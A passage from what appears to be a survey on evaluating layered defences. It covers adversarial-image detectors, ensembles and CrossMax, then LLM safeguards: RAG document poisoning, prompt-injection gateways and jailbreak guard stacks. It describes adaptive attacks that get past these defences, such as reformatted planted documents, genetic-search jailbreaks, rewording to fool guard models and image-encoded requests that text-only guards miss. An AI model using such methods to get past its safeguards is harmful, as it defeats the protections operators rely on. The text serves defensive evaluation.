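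He et al. assembled the third combination themselves, from three detectors that Carlini and Wagner had already beaten one at a time. One is a separate classifier for adversarial images, another takes input from the inner layers of the original network, and the last measures how unusual the values in that network's final hidden layer are. The system rejects an image if any of the three flags it.

The table gives the average size of the change each attack needed, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. The two undefended CIFAR-10 figures come from different networks.

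| Combined defence | Images | No defence | Strongest member | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | not given | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not given | 0.18 |

The combinations did make attacks harder. The three detectors increased the change an attacker needed to make by about 60%, and the specialists by 81%. On CIFAR-10 the changes were still invisible. He and colleagues call the change of 4.76 on MNIST "very small", which understates it, since it is about half the length of a typical MNIST image measured the same way. Their results show that an attacker can beat all the members at once, but they do not include accuracy at a fixed limit on the size of the change, where a modest increase in the change needed might stop attacks on some images.

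The second row is odd because fooling the combination took a smaller change than fooling one of its members alone. The search against colour reduction alone may have missed smaller changes, since it had no gradient to follow through the rounding. The two tests also differ slightly because the combined detector only compares probabilities, so an image near the boundary between two labels can pass even if the classifier still labels the colour-reduced copy correctly.

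To find out why the three detectors added so little, He and colleagues made adversarial images against each one separately and tested them on the other two.

| Images made against | Fooled the separate classifier | Fooled the inner-layer detector | Fooled the final-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Final-layer detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

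An attacker who fools either of the first two detectors nearly always fools the third, so the third adds very little. Images made against the third rarely fooled the others. He and colleagues think this transfer between detectors explains why the combination was weak. It probably explains part of the weakness, but low transfer would not have made the combination strong. Images made against the first detector fooled the second less than half the time, yet the joint attack fooled all three on every image.

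### Writing one loss for several members

For the three detectors, He and colleagues turned the whole system into a single classifier with an extra label, "detected". Carlini and Wagner had used the same construction for single detectors. Let F(x)_i be the classifier's logit for label i, out of N labels, and let D_j(x) be the score of detector j, which is positive when it flags the image. One flag is enough for a rejection, so the overall score is the highest:

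D(x) = max over j of D_j(x)

The new classifier G keeps the N original logits and adds one more:

G(x)_(N+1) = (D(x) + 1) · max over i of F(x)_i

If m is the highest original logit, "detected" has the highest logit overall when (D + 1)m > m, or equivalently D · m > 0. If m is positive, this happens exactly when D is positive, meaning at least one detector has flagged the image.

Suppose the original logits are 2.0 and 5.0. If the highest detector score is 0.2, the extra logit is 1.2 × 5.0, or 6.0, which exceeds 5.0, so the system detects the image. If the highest detector score is −0.1, the extra logit is 0.9 × 5.0, or 4.5, and the system misses it. The attacker can run an ordinary attack on G, aiming at any wrong label except "detected".

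The construction fails if the highest logit, m, is negative. With logits of −5.0 and −2.0 and a detector score of 0.2, the extra logit is −2.4, which is below −2.0, so G misses an image that the real system would reject. Using m + D(x) as the extra logit avoids the problem, because it is greater than m exactly when D(x) is positive, whatever the sign of m.

Taking the maximum also avoids mistaking a failed attack for a success, which adding the scores can cause. Detector scores of 0.5, −2.0 and −2.0 add up to −3.5, although the first detector still rejects the image. However, the maximum's gradient at each step comes only from the detector with the highest score, and lowering that score may raise another. Attackers can instead add up only the positive scores. That sum is zero exactly when no detector flags the image, and its gradient covers every detector that still does.

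More generally, the loss should follow the rule by which the defence combines its members.

| How the defence combines its members | What the attacker needs | A loss that matches |
|---|---|---|
| Any member can reject | No member flags the input | The highest score, or the sum of the positive scores |
| All classifiers must agree | Every classifier gives the wrong label t | The sum of their losses, each set to zero once that classifier gives t |
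| The system averages outputs | t leads in the average | A loss on the averaged output |
| Majority vote | More than half give t | The margin of the middle classifier |

A classifier's margin here is its logit for t minus its highest other logit. If three classifiers have margins of 1.2, 0.3 and −4.0, the median is 0.3, and t wins by two votes to one. The average is −0.83, so anyone judging by it would wrongly conclude that the attack had failed.

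A loss that does not match the rule may still work, as it did against EMPIR, in which three networks that store numbers with different precision vote on the answer. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average. This gave the 1.5% accuracy mentioned earlier, at a limit of 0.031. EMPIR's developers had reported 13.5% after 40 steps, at the much looser limit of 0.1.

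### Later ensembles of classifiers

Tramèr and colleagues studied EMPIR, ensemble diversity and error-correcting codes because these seemed to be the strongest defences that combine several models, and they found that all three failed.

The defence based on error-correcting codes gives each class a row of zeros and ones, and trains a separate classifier to predict each digit. The system then picks the class whose row is closest to the predictions. Suppose the row for dog is 00000 and the row for cat is 11100. If an attack on a picture of a dog flips only the first digit, the prediction is 10000, which is still closer to dog than to cat. An attacker has to flip two of the first three digits to change the answer to cat. All the classifiers read the same image, so one gradient can push several of them at once, and the attacker doesn't need a separate attack for each flip. Tramèr and colleagues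 brought accuracy below 5% by attacking the combined output, aiming at each of the nine wrong labels in turn from five starting points.

The ensemble diversity defence had a similar weakness. Its training objective rewards members for disagreeing about the training images but does not require them to disagree about the images an attacker constructs later.

ATHENA has many more members than any of these, and Meng and colleagues tested it against an attacker who knew all 22 of its CIFAR-100 classifiers. The attacker made a quick one-step change to the image against one member, then another, until enough members were wrong or the total change reached a limit, set as a fraction of the image's vector length. At a limit of 0.05, the vote was wrong on 7.4% of the attacked images. At 0.275, it was wrong on 71.8%, and each image fooled 18 of the 22 members on average.

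Meng and colleagues stress that the strongest images took 34 seconds each to make, 170 times as long as images made without regard to the defence, and were distorted enough for a person to notice. But 34 seconds would deter few attackers. In a similar test on MNIST, a separate detector caught 89.8% of the images, but they had not been designed to evade it. The attack was also weak. It stopped targeting each member of the defence once it had fooled that member, and did not check whether later changes to the image had undone the success. The 7.4% figure is therefore poor evidence about what a better attack could do within the tighter limit.

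*Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (Liao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) tested an ensemble with the same 72 transformations and similar voting rules. Among members whose transformations are reversible, such as shifts and rotations, adversarial images made against one member fooled another 59.71% of the time on average. Attacking a single member, chosen because its adversarial examples transferred best, reduced the whole ensemble's accuracy to 32.64% on average. With some attacks, combining the changes made against every member reduced accuracy further. With DeepFool, which had done little harm through a single member, accuracy fell to around 20%.

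Members with irreversible transformations, such as compression and noise removal, did better, with about 50% accuracy under PGD, but adding more of them hardly helped. Liao and colleagues conclude that the remaining robustness came from the transformations, not the number of members. Even the 50% may be too high, because they attacked these members only with transferred images. They did so because they could not carry a change back through an irreversible transformation, but BPDA offers a way around that problem.

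The same question arises in computer security, where many detectors of malware, network intrusions and spam are already ensembles. In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) ran 15 attacks on 12 such detectors and found that ordinary ensembles were not reliably more robust against adaptive attackers. They report better results for their own method, which trains on several attacks at once and searches for the best weight to give each. These results are encouraging, but they designed both the defence and the adaptive attack used to test it.

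### Combining the layers of one network

*Ensemble everything everywhere* treats the layers of a single network as members of an ensemble. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) found that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the network's intermediate layers still mostly represent a dog. So they trained a small classifier on each of several layers and combined the predictions. They reported about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. With adversarial training, they reported about 78% and 51%, which would have been records.

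They did not simply average the layers' predictions, because one very confident layer could then outweigh the rest. Their rule, CrossMax, has three steps:

1. In each layer's predictions, subtract the layer's highest logit from all its logits.
2. For each label, subtract the highest value that any layer now gives it.
3. For each label, take the middle value across the layers, or the k-th highest, and pick the label with the highest result.

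In the invented example below, an attack has fooled only layer C.

| | Dog | Cat | Dog after steps 1 and 2 | Cat after steps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Layer B | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Layer C | 0 | 12 | −12 | 0 |
| Average | 2.3 | 4.7 | | |
| Middle value | | | 0 | −2 |

CrossMax gives "dog" where averaging gives "cat". Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that, on ten separately trained networks, CrossMax gave 17 times the robust accuracy of a standard ensemble on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 6/255.

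But CrossMax also makes the gradient less reliable for an attacker. The score for cat depends on the layer that holds the middle value and on the few values subtracted from it. As the image changes, a different layer can hold the middle value, and a direction that helped the attack may stop helping. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, which gave them a gradient from all the layers at once. They made adversarial examples against this version and tested them on the real defence.

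| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim, without adversarial training | about 72% | about 48% |
| AutoAttack on the released code | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, made against the averaging version | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With gradients averaged over the defence's random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
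| Best of this attack and an adapted APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These are the corrected figures. The first two rows differ because the original paper used larger models and longer training. Zhang and colleagues could not test those models, or the ones with adversarial training, because neither the models nor their training code was public. The claims of 78% and 51% are therefore untested, but the same combination rule would make any AutoAttack result for those models doubtful.

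The original evaluation would also have failed the planted-weakness test of Zimmermann and colleagues, because its attack found the planted adversarial example only 60% of the time. The idea for the defence came from the finding that intermediate layers still recognise the dog in images made to fool only the final output, whereas the later attack targeted the layers together.

### Layers in language-model systems

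Language model developers often put safeguards in sequence, and static tests can mislead them in the same way. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found that a standard attack never got past their layered safeguards on a set of clearly harmful requests, while an attack designed for layered systems succeeded 71% of the time.

*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure of its own defence. The defence protects retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions using documents found by a search. An attacker who can add documents to the collection can plant false answers. The first layer of the defence screens each document for suspicious features. The second ranks the retrieved documents by their source, their relevance and how well they agree with each other. The third has language models from three different companies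 read the remaining documents and vote. If the models disagree too much, the system drops the least trusted documents and asks the models again.

Mohanty and colleagues tested 100 questions on each of two collections, with five planted documents per question. They took the false text from an earlier attack. For the adaptive version, they changed only the formatting of the documents.

| Collection | Defence | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
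|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 79% | 56% |
| Natural Questions | Three layers | 1% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | None | 89% | 86% |
| HotpotQA | Three layers | 10% | 85% |

The excellent result against the static attack depended on one check in the first layer. Each planted document in Natural Questions scored exactly 0.5 on that check, the threshold for blocking. After the change in formatting, all 500 documents passed, leaving only the other two layers to stop the attack.

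The two layers failed together because both rely on the same retrieved documents. The second layer favours documents that agree with each other, as planted documents do. Mohanty and colleagues had expected this to become a problem once more than half the retrieved documents were false, but it began when about 21% were false on Natural Questions and 25% on HotpotQA. This happened even though the second layer had an unrealistic advantage, since the planted documents were labelled as untrusted.

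The next table shows the results on Natural Questions when the researchers set how many of the five retrieved documents were false. Agreement runs from 0 to 1, and the last column counts the questions on which the third layer discarded a genuine document.

| False documents | Attack succeeds | Agreement between models | Genuine document dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
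| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

The three models agreed most when they were almost always wrong. Although they came from different companies, their votes were not independent, because all three had read the same false documents.

On Natural Questions, the defended system did slightly worse than the undefended one under the adaptive attack. Mohanty and colleagues say this happened because the step that drops the least trusted documents removed genuine evidence. Their controlled test gives this explanation little support, since the step dropped genuine documents mainly when few or none of the documents were false. The difference did not recur on HotpotQA, so the evidence that the defence does harm is weaker than the evidence that its later layers fail.

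Mohanty and colleagues' conclusion that the three-layer defence gives no protection depends on comparing the same attack with and without it. An attacker facing no defence would choose the static attack, which succeeds 79% of the time on Natural Questions. Against the three layers, the adaptive attack works better, succeeding 62% of the time. By that comparison, the defence lowered the success rate of the best known attack by 17 percentage points on Natural Questions and by 4 on HotpotQA. Even this benefit may disappear under a stronger attack, since Mohanty and colleagues did not write new false text or search for better documents.

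## Measuring what each member contributes

Attacking a combined defence as a whole shows how well it works, but not which members are responsible. Operators need to know which members help, because each one may add delay, computing costs or false refusals. The usual method is ablation, in which the tester removes or disables a member and attacks the remaining defence again.

### The ablation procedure

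The tester measures attack success on:

- the undefended model
- the model with each member alone
- the complete defence
- the complete defence without each member in turn

A defence with seven members therefore needs 16 tests. With two members, four are enough, because removing one leaves the other alone.

Testing the undefended model shows whether the attack works and how much the model refuses without help. Testing a member alone shows how strong it is, and removing it from the complete defence shows what it adds to the others. Those two results can differ greatly, as in this invented example.

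| Members in place | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A alone | 30% |
| B alone | 32% |
| C alone | 60% |
| A, B and C | 15% |
| B and C (A removed) | 17% |
| A and C (B removed) | 16% |
| A and B (C removed) | 29% |

C is the weakest member alone but adds the most, since removing it raises attack success by 14 points. Removing only A or only B makes almost no difference because they stop mostly the same attacks, but removing both would leave only C and an attack success rate of 60%. After removing one member, the tester should therefore repeat the ablation on the rest.

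When a defence combines several techniques, Carlini and colleagues also ask its developers to explain why the combination should help. Ablation can then test that explanation. For instance, if C is meant to catch attacks that A and B miss, removing it should let those attacks through.

#### Why each test needs a fresh attack

Attacking once and replaying the same inputs on every version of the defence saves time but gives misleading results. Attacks made against the undefended model are static attacks on any member added later, so that member will look too strong. Attacks made against the complete defence make a member look less useful than it is when they are replayed after its removal. They include changes that serve only to get past that member, and a new attack could drop those changes and would probably succeed more often.

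A fixed attack may also never reach some of the members. *MutMem* (2026), which proposes protections for the stored memory of AI agents, describes an attack that planted false entries for 100 targets. The baseline system retrieved false entries for 94 targets. Signed labels on the stored entries removed every false entry, so a detector added after them changed nothing, and a final step that withholds false entries from the model had none to withhold. The paper rightly makes no claim about how well that last step works. Testing it would take an attack that gets past the labels, or a run with the labels disabled.

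Old attacks are still worth trying alongside new ones. If attack success falls when the tester removes a member that only blocks inputs, as it did with the Protect AI filter on GPT-5 Mini, the new search was too weak.

### Switching a member off

Some defences run fast checks on every input and send only the unclear cases to a slower classifier. If the tester switches the classifier off to measure its contribution, the result depends on how the defence then handles those cases.

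Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, measured this on BARBICAN, a gateway from their own research group that screens an agent's tool calls for prompt injection. They ran 25,000 fixed prompts through it, half of them attacks. BARBICAN sent 7,453 uncertain prompts to its classifier.

| Change to the classifier | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Off, and the gateway provisionally allows the uncertain inputs | 674 |
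| Off, and the inputs stay unresolved, so the gateway blocks most of them | 135 |
| Off, and the gateway's own fallback treats them as attacks | 12 |
| On, but it always answers "attack" | 12 |
| On, but it always answers "harmless" | 140 |

The three ways of switching the classifier off give results that differ by a factor of 56. Most of the 674 changes came from the new treatment of uncertain inputs and had little to do with the classifier's judgement.

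Holding the classifier's answer constant avoids this problem because the rest of the gateway works as before. The last two rows add up to 152 inputs for which the answer could matter, all of them attacks. On these prompts, no classifier in that position could do better than one that always answers "attack". The real classifier did slightly worse, since always answering "attack" changed 12 decisions, all for the better. A much stronger classifier changed only 16 decisions in the same position, but it changed 1,015 when the researchers moved it to an earlier stage, where it helped decide which inputs were uncertain.

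BARBICAN is an extreme case, because 97% of the inputs that reached its classifier were attacks. In a simulated chain of public classifiers, where 48% were attacks, the methods gave results within a factor of about three of each other. The researchers also reused fixed prompts, and an adaptive attacker might find inputs for which the classifier matters more. Their advice is easy to follow, though. A report should state what happened to the removed member's inputs and how many of them were attacks, and include runs with the member's answer fixed each way. Of 19 layered defences they surveyed, 16 measured contributions by removing or isolating members, but none tried fixing a member's answer.

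### Correlated failure

Members that fail on the same inputs add less to each other than their separate scores suggest. Let X₁ be 1 if an input gets past member 1 and 0 if it does not, and define X₂ in the same way for member 2. Their averages are the two failure rates, p₁ and p₂. The product X₁X₂ is 1 only if the input gets past both members, so its average is the joint failure rate. The correlation between X₁ and X₂ is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

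ρ = ( P(both fail) − p₁p₂ ) / √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

If one member lets through 65% of attacks and the other 75%, and their failures are independent, 0.65 × 0.75, or about 49%, of attacks get past both. If their failures have a correlation of 0.6, that rises to 0.49 + 0.6 × 0.21, or about 61%. The better member alone lets through 65%, so adding the other reduces the rate by about 4 percentage points instead of 16.

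The joint rate can never be higher than the lower of the two separate rates, which limits how large ρ can be. For p₁ ≤ p₂,

ρ_max = √( p₁(1 − p₂) / ( p₂(1 − p₁) ) )

In the example, the limit is 0.79, and at that correlation the second member adds nothing. Testers should therefore report the limit alongside the correlation, since 0.6 may be close to complete overlap for one pair and far from it for another.

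*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured joint failures among a set of 174 hand-written rules and four language models acting as judges, using 560 agent actions that a defence should block. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If they had failed independently, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time, a correlation of about 0.43. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions, but only 1.3% were missed by both the rules and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected from independent failures. Choosing judges from different companies did not reliably help.

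A member's accuracy alone was a poor guide to what it added. Extra rules for cloud services lowered the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting referrals to a human as misses), but they caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. Low correlation between a member's errors and those of the other members doesn't guarantee a large contribution either. The rules missed 53% of a set of actions they were not written for, so even if the rules and a judge failed independently, the rules would let through about half of what the judge missed.

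Yang's test had no adaptive attacker, so the near-independence of rules and judges describes ordinary errors better than deliberate attacks.

### Three questions about seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did use adaptive attacks. They point out that testers often confuse three questions:

- If the attacker makes a new attack for each member, do the same forbidden requests get past all of them?
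- If two members see the same prompt, do they fail together?
- How often does an attacker who targets the whole system succeed?

The formula for joint failure covers only cases where the same prompt gets past every member. An attacker might get a request past one member by wording it fluently and past another by disguising it, even though neither version would get past both. The whole system can also behave differently from its members tested separately, because a member that rewrites the prompt changes what later members receive.

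The researchers put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training, and ran two attacks three times each, independently, on 100 forbidden requests. One attack used a genetic search to recombine ready-made sentences around the request. In the other, a language model read the target's reply and rewrote its own prompt. The genetic search tried a median of 720 candidates per request, compared with 24 for the rewriting model.

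The table gives attack success with each safeguard alone. The "either" column counts an input as a success if at least one of the two attacks works on it. False refusals are out of 100 harmless requests.

| Safeguard | How it works | Genetic search | Rewriting model | Either | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 76% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 75% | 8% |
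| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks text with unusual surface features | 74% | 24% | 77% | 8% |
| Early probe | Classifies the model's internal values at an early layer | 75% | 21% | 78% | 15% |
| Middle probe | The same at a middle layer | 73% | 21% | 76% | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | Standing instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 7% | 76% | 39% |
| Perturbation vote | Alters copies of the prompt and takes a vote on the replies | 65% | 19% | 69% | 20% |
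| Guard model | A separate model checks the prompt and the reply | 3% | 19% | 21% | 26% |

Against the genetic search, the guard model stopped nearly every attack, the perturbation vote helped a little, and the other five defences made no measurable difference. The rewriting model got past the guard 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the genetic search's budget, because it reworded requests so that the guard classified them as harmless.

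Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the guard still stopped 81% of those attempts. But 78% of them failed even with no safeguard, so the guard contributed very little against this attacker. The refusal prompt, which was useless against the genetic search, did best here. A tester using only one of the attacks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about at least one of these members. Over both attacks, the guard is clearly the strongest, at 21% compared with 76% for the undefended model.

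#### Repeating the attack with no defence

When the researchers attacked each safeguard separately with the genetic search, the same requests tended to get past all of them. Among the fifteen pairs that did not include the guard, correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Repeated attacks on the undefended model had similar correlations with each other (0.56, 0.64 and 0.66, an average of 0.62). The overlap between safeguards may therefore not be evidence that they share weaknesses.

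The two probes were the most strongly correlated pair of safeguards, but their correlation was only 0.03 above that average, less than the spread between the three repeats. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any pair shares a weakness beyond what the requests, the attack and the grading already produce. It does not show that the safeguards fail independently, which would require correlations near zero.

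#### Allowing for difficult requests

Members' failures are correlated partly because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Suppose half the requests get past any member 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and that two members fail independently on any given request. Each member then fails on half of all attempts. Both fail on (0.9² + 0.1²)/2, or 41%, instead of the 25% expected if their failures were independent across all attempts, and the correlation is 0.64.

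Alotaibi and Ahmed estimate this effect with a model in which the log-odds of request i getting past member d are

α_d + u_i

where α_d depends on the member and u_i on how easy the request is. If the easiness of requests were all that the members shared, the model predicts an average correlation of 0.49 for the pairs without the guard. The observed average was 0.585, so difficulty accounts for about 83% of it. A simpler method, which adjusts for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, gives 71%.

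This helps explain why members fail together, but it does not reduce the risk. In the invented example, the attacker still succeeds 41% of the time, whatever the cause. The adjustment prevents a developer from replacing one member with another because they wrongly believe the two mechanisms share a blind spot.

#### Scoring the undefended model on the same prompts

To find out whether members fail on the same prompts, the researchers collected 800 final prompts from their searches and ran every safeguard on all of them. The likelihood filter and the early probe didn't block a single prompt, so their results matched those of the undefended model exactly. They therefore had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other, which would normally mean that they had identical weaknesses. The token-anomaly filter blocked 7 prompts and the middle probe 30, so four of the seven members did almost nothing.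 A tester could easily have missed this without the undefended model in the comparison.

A member can also block many prompts without providing much protection. When the test was repeated on Llama-2-7B, which refuses far more readily, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts. Its results still correlated at 0.97 with the undefended model's, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295 but stopped more attacks that would have worked.

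Running the same prompts on the undefended model also showed that the baseline underestimated what the attacker could do. On Llama-2, the genetic search succeeded 15% of the time with no defence and 50% of the time against the perturbation vote. The prompts found against the perturbation vote also worked 42% of the time on the undefended model, so most of the increase came from better prompts rather than from the defence making the model easier to attack.

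#### Attacking the whole system

The researchers then used the genetic search to attack several combinations as complete systems. They compared the results with a prediction based on the separate tests, which was the share of requests that had got past every member when each was attacked alone.

| Combination | Predicted | Measured | Best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
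| Six, without the guard | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and perturbation vote | 59% | 66% | 65% |

Based on tests of each member separately, the expected improvement from combining the six weaker members was 17 points, but the actual improvement was 7 points. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. On Llama-2, the six members together let through 6% of attacks, compared with a predicted 1%.

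Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between members. Chance in the search probably explains much of it. An attack that succeeds 74% of the time does not succeed on the same requests in every run, and the correlation between undefended runs was only 0.62. With those figures, the joint failure formula gives

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

The method predicts 67% for two members that do nothing, when the real figure would be 74%. This gap is about the same size as those found for the pairs. The method counts every search that fails by bad luck as protection, so predictions from separate tests will tend to be too favourable even if the members do not interact.

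The false refusals provide better evidence of interaction. The seven safeguards together refused 83 of the 100 harmless requests, compared with the 60 expected from testing each one separately. No safeguard had refused any of the other 23 on its own. The refusal prompt and the perturbation vote both change how the model replies, and together they produced refusals that neither produced alone. The complete system also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from a separate benchmark.

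#### How reliable the grading was

These results depend on an automated grader. When the researchers gave it the same response twice, its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded changed 4.7% of the time, so they took the majority of five judgements. The grader also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, mostly from successful attacks. Counting those as failed attacks would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most members, so the researchers passed them to a second grader, which judged 167 to be successes.

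The two graders agreed on between 78% and 87% of a sample of other responses. One of the researchers also labelled 618 responses without seeing the graders' verdicts, most of them chosen because they were hard to judge. The researcher counted 494 successes where the graders had counted 402, which suggests that the published rates are somewhat low. When these human labels replaced the graders', still no pair of members had a correlation clearly above that of the undefended runs. Grading errors of this size could easily explain the differences between safeguards that scored from 72% to 75%, but not the difference between 3% and 74%.

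The study covers only two small, old models and single-turn jailbreaks, so its results are weak evidence about the safeguards of a current chatbot. Its methods also need attacks that succeed fairly often. On Llama-2, the correlations between undefended runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, which is too wide a range to serve as a baseline. Any strong defence would cause the same problem.

### Who produced the refusals

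A guarded chatbot can refuse a request in two ways. The guard may block it, or the guard may let it through and the model itself may refuse. An attack success rate does not distinguish between them. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, show how to separate them at almost no cost. When the guard blocks a request, the system returns a fixed message and never queries the model. The tester can therefore count exact copies of that message as the guard's refusals and have a grader identify the model's refusals among the remaining responses. If G is the number of blocks and M the number of refusals by the model, the guard's share is

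G / (G + M)

The researchers tested WildGuard, a text-only guard model, in front of two open models that accept text and images. They used 100 harmful requests for each combination of model and encoding.

| What the guard received | Blocked by the guard | Refused by the model | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The encoded request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
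| The original request, before encoding | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The guard scored zero in the top row because it never received the images, not because it misjudged them. It also blocked no harmless images. In a related test on one model, a system with a text-only guard refused 91 of 100 requests in images, and a system with a guard that can read images refused all 100. Despite the similar totals, the text-only guard produced none of its system's refusals, while the image-reading guard produced 99.

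The number of requests a guard blocks can overstate what it adds, because the model might have refused some of them without it. In the realistic setting, where the guard received the encoded text, it blocked 28 to 30 requests, but attack success was only 9 to 20 points lower than for the undefended model. Measuring what the guard adds therefore requires a test without it. The attacks used fixed encodings, so neither figure shows how the guard would perform against an adaptive attacker.

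#### What a defence may read during a test

The 99% in the last row could never occur in real use, because the evaluator gave the guard the original request from the benchmark's records. A real attacker sends only an encoded version, so that the defence won't recognise the request. Attack success was 1% when the guard saw the original, compared with 25% to 48% when it saw only what the attacker had sent.

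This mistake is easy to make because benchmark records often include the original request alongside the altered version. A defence called ECSO has the model check its own answer and, if the answer looks harmful, describe the image in words and answer again without it. ECSO's public code has a single field for the prompt, so it cannot distinguish the original request from the altered one. With access to the original request, ECSO lowered attack success by up to 63 points. When it had only the attacker's version in that same case, the reduction was 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

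Zhang and colleagues expected the original request to help ECSO recognise harm. They tested this by giving the request to one stage at a time. Giving it to the harm check made no measurable difference. The effect came from giving it to the stage that writes the final answer, because the model then answers a different prompt from the one the attacker sent and can refuse it.

How much access to the original request helps a defence depends on how the defence uses it. Access improved the guard's results by 24 to 47 points and ECSO's by 12 to 36. It made no significant difference to SemanticSmooth, which paraphrases the attacker's prompt several times and uses the original request only to choose among the resulting answers. A tester should therefore trace the input of every stage and confirm that the deployed system would have that input. Saving the exact text each member received makes this easy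 to check afterwards.

### Deciding whether a member earns its cost

A member's contribution is the difference between the complete defence with it and without it, each tested under the strongest attacks on that version. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show how uneven contributions can be. The guard model alone let through 9 of 300 attempts by the genetic search and refused 26% of harmless requests. Adding the other six safeguards reduced the successful attempts to 7, a difference that could easily be chance, and raised false refusals to 83%. Against that attack, the guard was worth including, but the other six together were not. The refusal prompt might still be worth adding to the guard against the rewriting model, but showing this would take a separate test of the two together, and the prompt alone refused 39% of harmless requests.

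The comparison is fairer if the defence has the same rate of false refusals with and without the member. Almost any detector catches more attacks if the operator makes it stricter, so a new member may seem useful only because the system now refuses more. After removing a member, the tester can lower the thresholds of the others until false refusals return to their earlier level, and then attack again. If the smaller defence does as well, the member was not needed.

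*Constitutional Classifiers++* makes this kind of comparison, with every version set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. One member is a probe that reads values the chatbot has already computed, so it needs almost no extra computing power. Combining it with a small guard model worked better than a combination of separate guard models that used more computing power. When the probe also selected which exchanges to send to the small guard, the system could be more robust than that guard alone while using about a hundredth of the computing power. A member can therefore be worth including because it reduces the computing power the others use, even if it stops few attacks that they would miss.

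Some operators will want to keep a member as a backup in case another fails. That can be reasonable even if removing it from the complete defence makes no difference, but the tester should then disable the member it is meant to back up and repeat the attack with and without the backup. If the attack succeeds equally often, the backup will not help when it is needed.

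## Finding the weaknesses that remain

A defence with a low average attack success rate may still fail most of the time on some kinds of input. An attacker needs to find only one such kind, so the tester has to learn which kinds of input the defence fails on, as well as how often it fails overall.

### Mapping the failures

The tester starts with a table with one row for each input and one column for each attack, and marks which attacks worked on which inputs. The tester then labels each row with the class of image or type of harm, the channel through which the input arrives (such as a message, a web page or an image), the language and the length, and labels each column with the attack's family. Grouping the results by these labels shows which kinds of inputs and attacks the defence fails on.

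In this invented example, a chatbot accepts messages and attached files, and 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, or 5%.

| | English | Other languages | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 5 of 500 (1%) | 5 of 250 (2%) | 10 of 750 (1.3%) |
| Attached file | 10 of 200 (5%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 40 of 250 (16%) |
| All | 15 of 700 (2.1%) | 35 of 300 (11.7%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |

Attacks in files in other languages succeed 60% of the time. A tester who grouped the results only by channel would see no success rate above 16%, and one who grouped them only by language would see none above 12%. The overall rate also depends on how many attacks the tester tried in each group. With 500 attempts in the worst group instead of 50, the overall rate for the same defence would have been 22%.

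The mix of attack families can distort an average in the same way. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) tried fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play, about 50,000 times on each model it tested, and at most 0.2% of these attempts worked. But it concluded that sustained automated attacks could reliably break the same models. An average over all attempts would mostly reflect the disguises.

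The success of an attack also depends on the length of the conversation. In tests for Cisco's *proprietary problems*, single-turn attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.7% against GPT-5.4. Over several turns, the rates rose to 11.2% and 24.7%, so attacks succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5.4, although the two models had looked about equally safe in single-turn tests. Many maps don't show how weaknesses vary by language, because most testing is still in English only, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025).

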